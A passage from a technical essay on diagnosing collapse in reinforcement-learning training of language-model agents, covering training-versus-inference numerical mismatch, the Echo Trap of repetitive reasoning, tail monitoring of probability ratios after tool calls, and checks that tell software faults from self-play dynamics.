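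In smaller runs by Marek and Ryabinin, training with the clipping rules of PPO and DAPO survived old data but collapsed under low precision. With old data, score centering did worse alone than combined with token weights. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also found that score centering can fail once the model has moved far from the policy that generated the data. The paper adds a KL penalty that ties the model to that policy instead of to the starting model. Combined with truncated weights, this gave the best final scores on all six of the paper's agent tasks, from a 14.3% improvement on one to 9.9 times the best competing score on another. In the VeXact experiments, the correction that came closest to the exact run combined truncated token weights with rejecting whole responses. Both results favor combining corrections, although the thresholds still need tuning.

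A lower learning rate also helps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed in *Beyond Precision* that gradient noise and mismatch grow together during training, and that smaller updates suppress the mismatch. They recommend a special learning-rate schedule, and they warn in the later version of the paper that masking and clipping can lead to collapse in long runs. If they are right, the low learning rate in Seirênes may have protected it from numerical trouble as well as from an unstable game.

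### RAGEN and the Echo Trap

Agents can also collapse by repeating themselves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on simple tasks, such as choosing between two slot machines (Bandit), pushing boxes in a maze (Sokoban) and crossing slippery ice (Frozen Lake). The models improved, then collapsed. On Bandit, their early responses contained varied reasoning about what the options might mean, while late ones repeated a fixed template. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap.

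| Task | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |
| Frozen Lake | Drops at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |

The reward columns are for PPO. The spread fell first in two of the three tasks, and the gradient spikes came last or together with the collapse, after which recovery was unlikely. Entropy declined steadily in a healthy run but rose quickly or moved erratically in some that collapsed, and it has no clear place in the order.

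A falling spread is an ambiguous warning, as is a high share of dead groups. On Frozen Lake, the spread fell while performance was nearly optimal. The loss of reward signal may have led to the collapse that followed, because a small bonus for high entropy and a penalty for badly formatted answers would then have had more influence on the updates. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

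The main fix keeps only the prompts with the most varied rewards. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of prompts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. But the filter also reduces the number of optimizer steps per training step. If collapse came after a fixed number of optimizer steps, keeping 75% would delay it from step 100 to step 133, and keeping 50% would delay it to step 200, the length of the longest runs. The filter may do more than slow training down, but these figures don't show that it does. Removing the KL penalty and raising the upper clipping limit also extended stable training. GRPO benefited less from the filter than PPO did.

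*RAGEN-2* (2026) follows up with a better indicator: how well one can tell from a piece of reasoning which input it belongs to. This measure declined well before task success did, while the entropy of the reasoning for each input stayed high. The model still varied its words, but its reasoning depended less and less on the problem.

Neither the reward spread nor this new measure would detect a software mismatch. Wang and colleagues didn't track such a mismatch, so one could have contributed to their gradient spikes.

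### Watching the tail

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes instability that begins in a small part of the data. In long runs with tools, the average KL, reward and entropy stayed stable while extreme probability ratios became more common in text that followed a tool's output. The reference model often assigns low probability to parts of such text. Lu similarly attributes collapses in tool use to unfamiliar tool output, which leads the model to write more low-probability tokens, where the two programs differ most.

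Microsoft therefore tracks the 95th percentile of the absolute log ratio, separately for tokens before and after tool calls. In a small reproduction, this percentile rose steadily for tokens after tool calls and stayed flat or fell for other tokens. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the rise.

The evidence is thin, as Microsoft partly acknowledges. The experiments were short, and the account gives no threshold at which to intervene. It also measures the ratio against a "reference policy". If that policy is the starting model, a growing tail could simply mean that the agent has learned to handle tool output.

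The 95th percentile can also miss the most extreme cases. In a batch of 25,600 tokens, 1,280 lie above it, so the handful of tokens that probably caused Tava's spikes would hardly change it. The maximum would reflect them, but it is noisy from batch to batch. Logging both, along with the effective sample size, adds little overhead.

### Telling a software fault from a fault in the game

The most direct check is to compute the trainer's probabilities for freshly generated text before any update and compare them with the generator's. The weights are identical at that point, so any difference comes from the software. The SWIFT training library's manual, *training inference mismatch*, describes a setting that logs these differences without changing the training, while other checks need an extra run.

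| Check | If the software is the cause | If the game is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare both programs on the same tokens | Differences grow before the reward falls | Differences stay small and steady |
| Resume from an early checkpoint with matching programs | Collapse disappears | Collapse returns |
| Replace the adversary with a stored set of its challenges | Collapse returns | Collapse disappears or changes |
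| Give every response a reward of 1, with no baseline | The policy drifts in a consistent direction | The policy wanders only at random |

The second and third checks need a control run, restarted from the same checkpoint with nothing changed. Without it, a recovery that happened by chance could be credited to the change. The third check is also harder to interpret because a stored set eventually repeats, and training on repeated data can itself cause collapse. The last check follows from the drift formula and works only without a group baseline.

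A self-play run can have both faults at once. An adversary rewarded for confusing the reasoner may push it into unusual text, as tool output seems to do, and the two programs disagree most on such text. The adversary would then trigger a collapse that matching the programs could prevent. Recording the mismatch separately for each role, and for responses with and without a hint, would show whether this happens.
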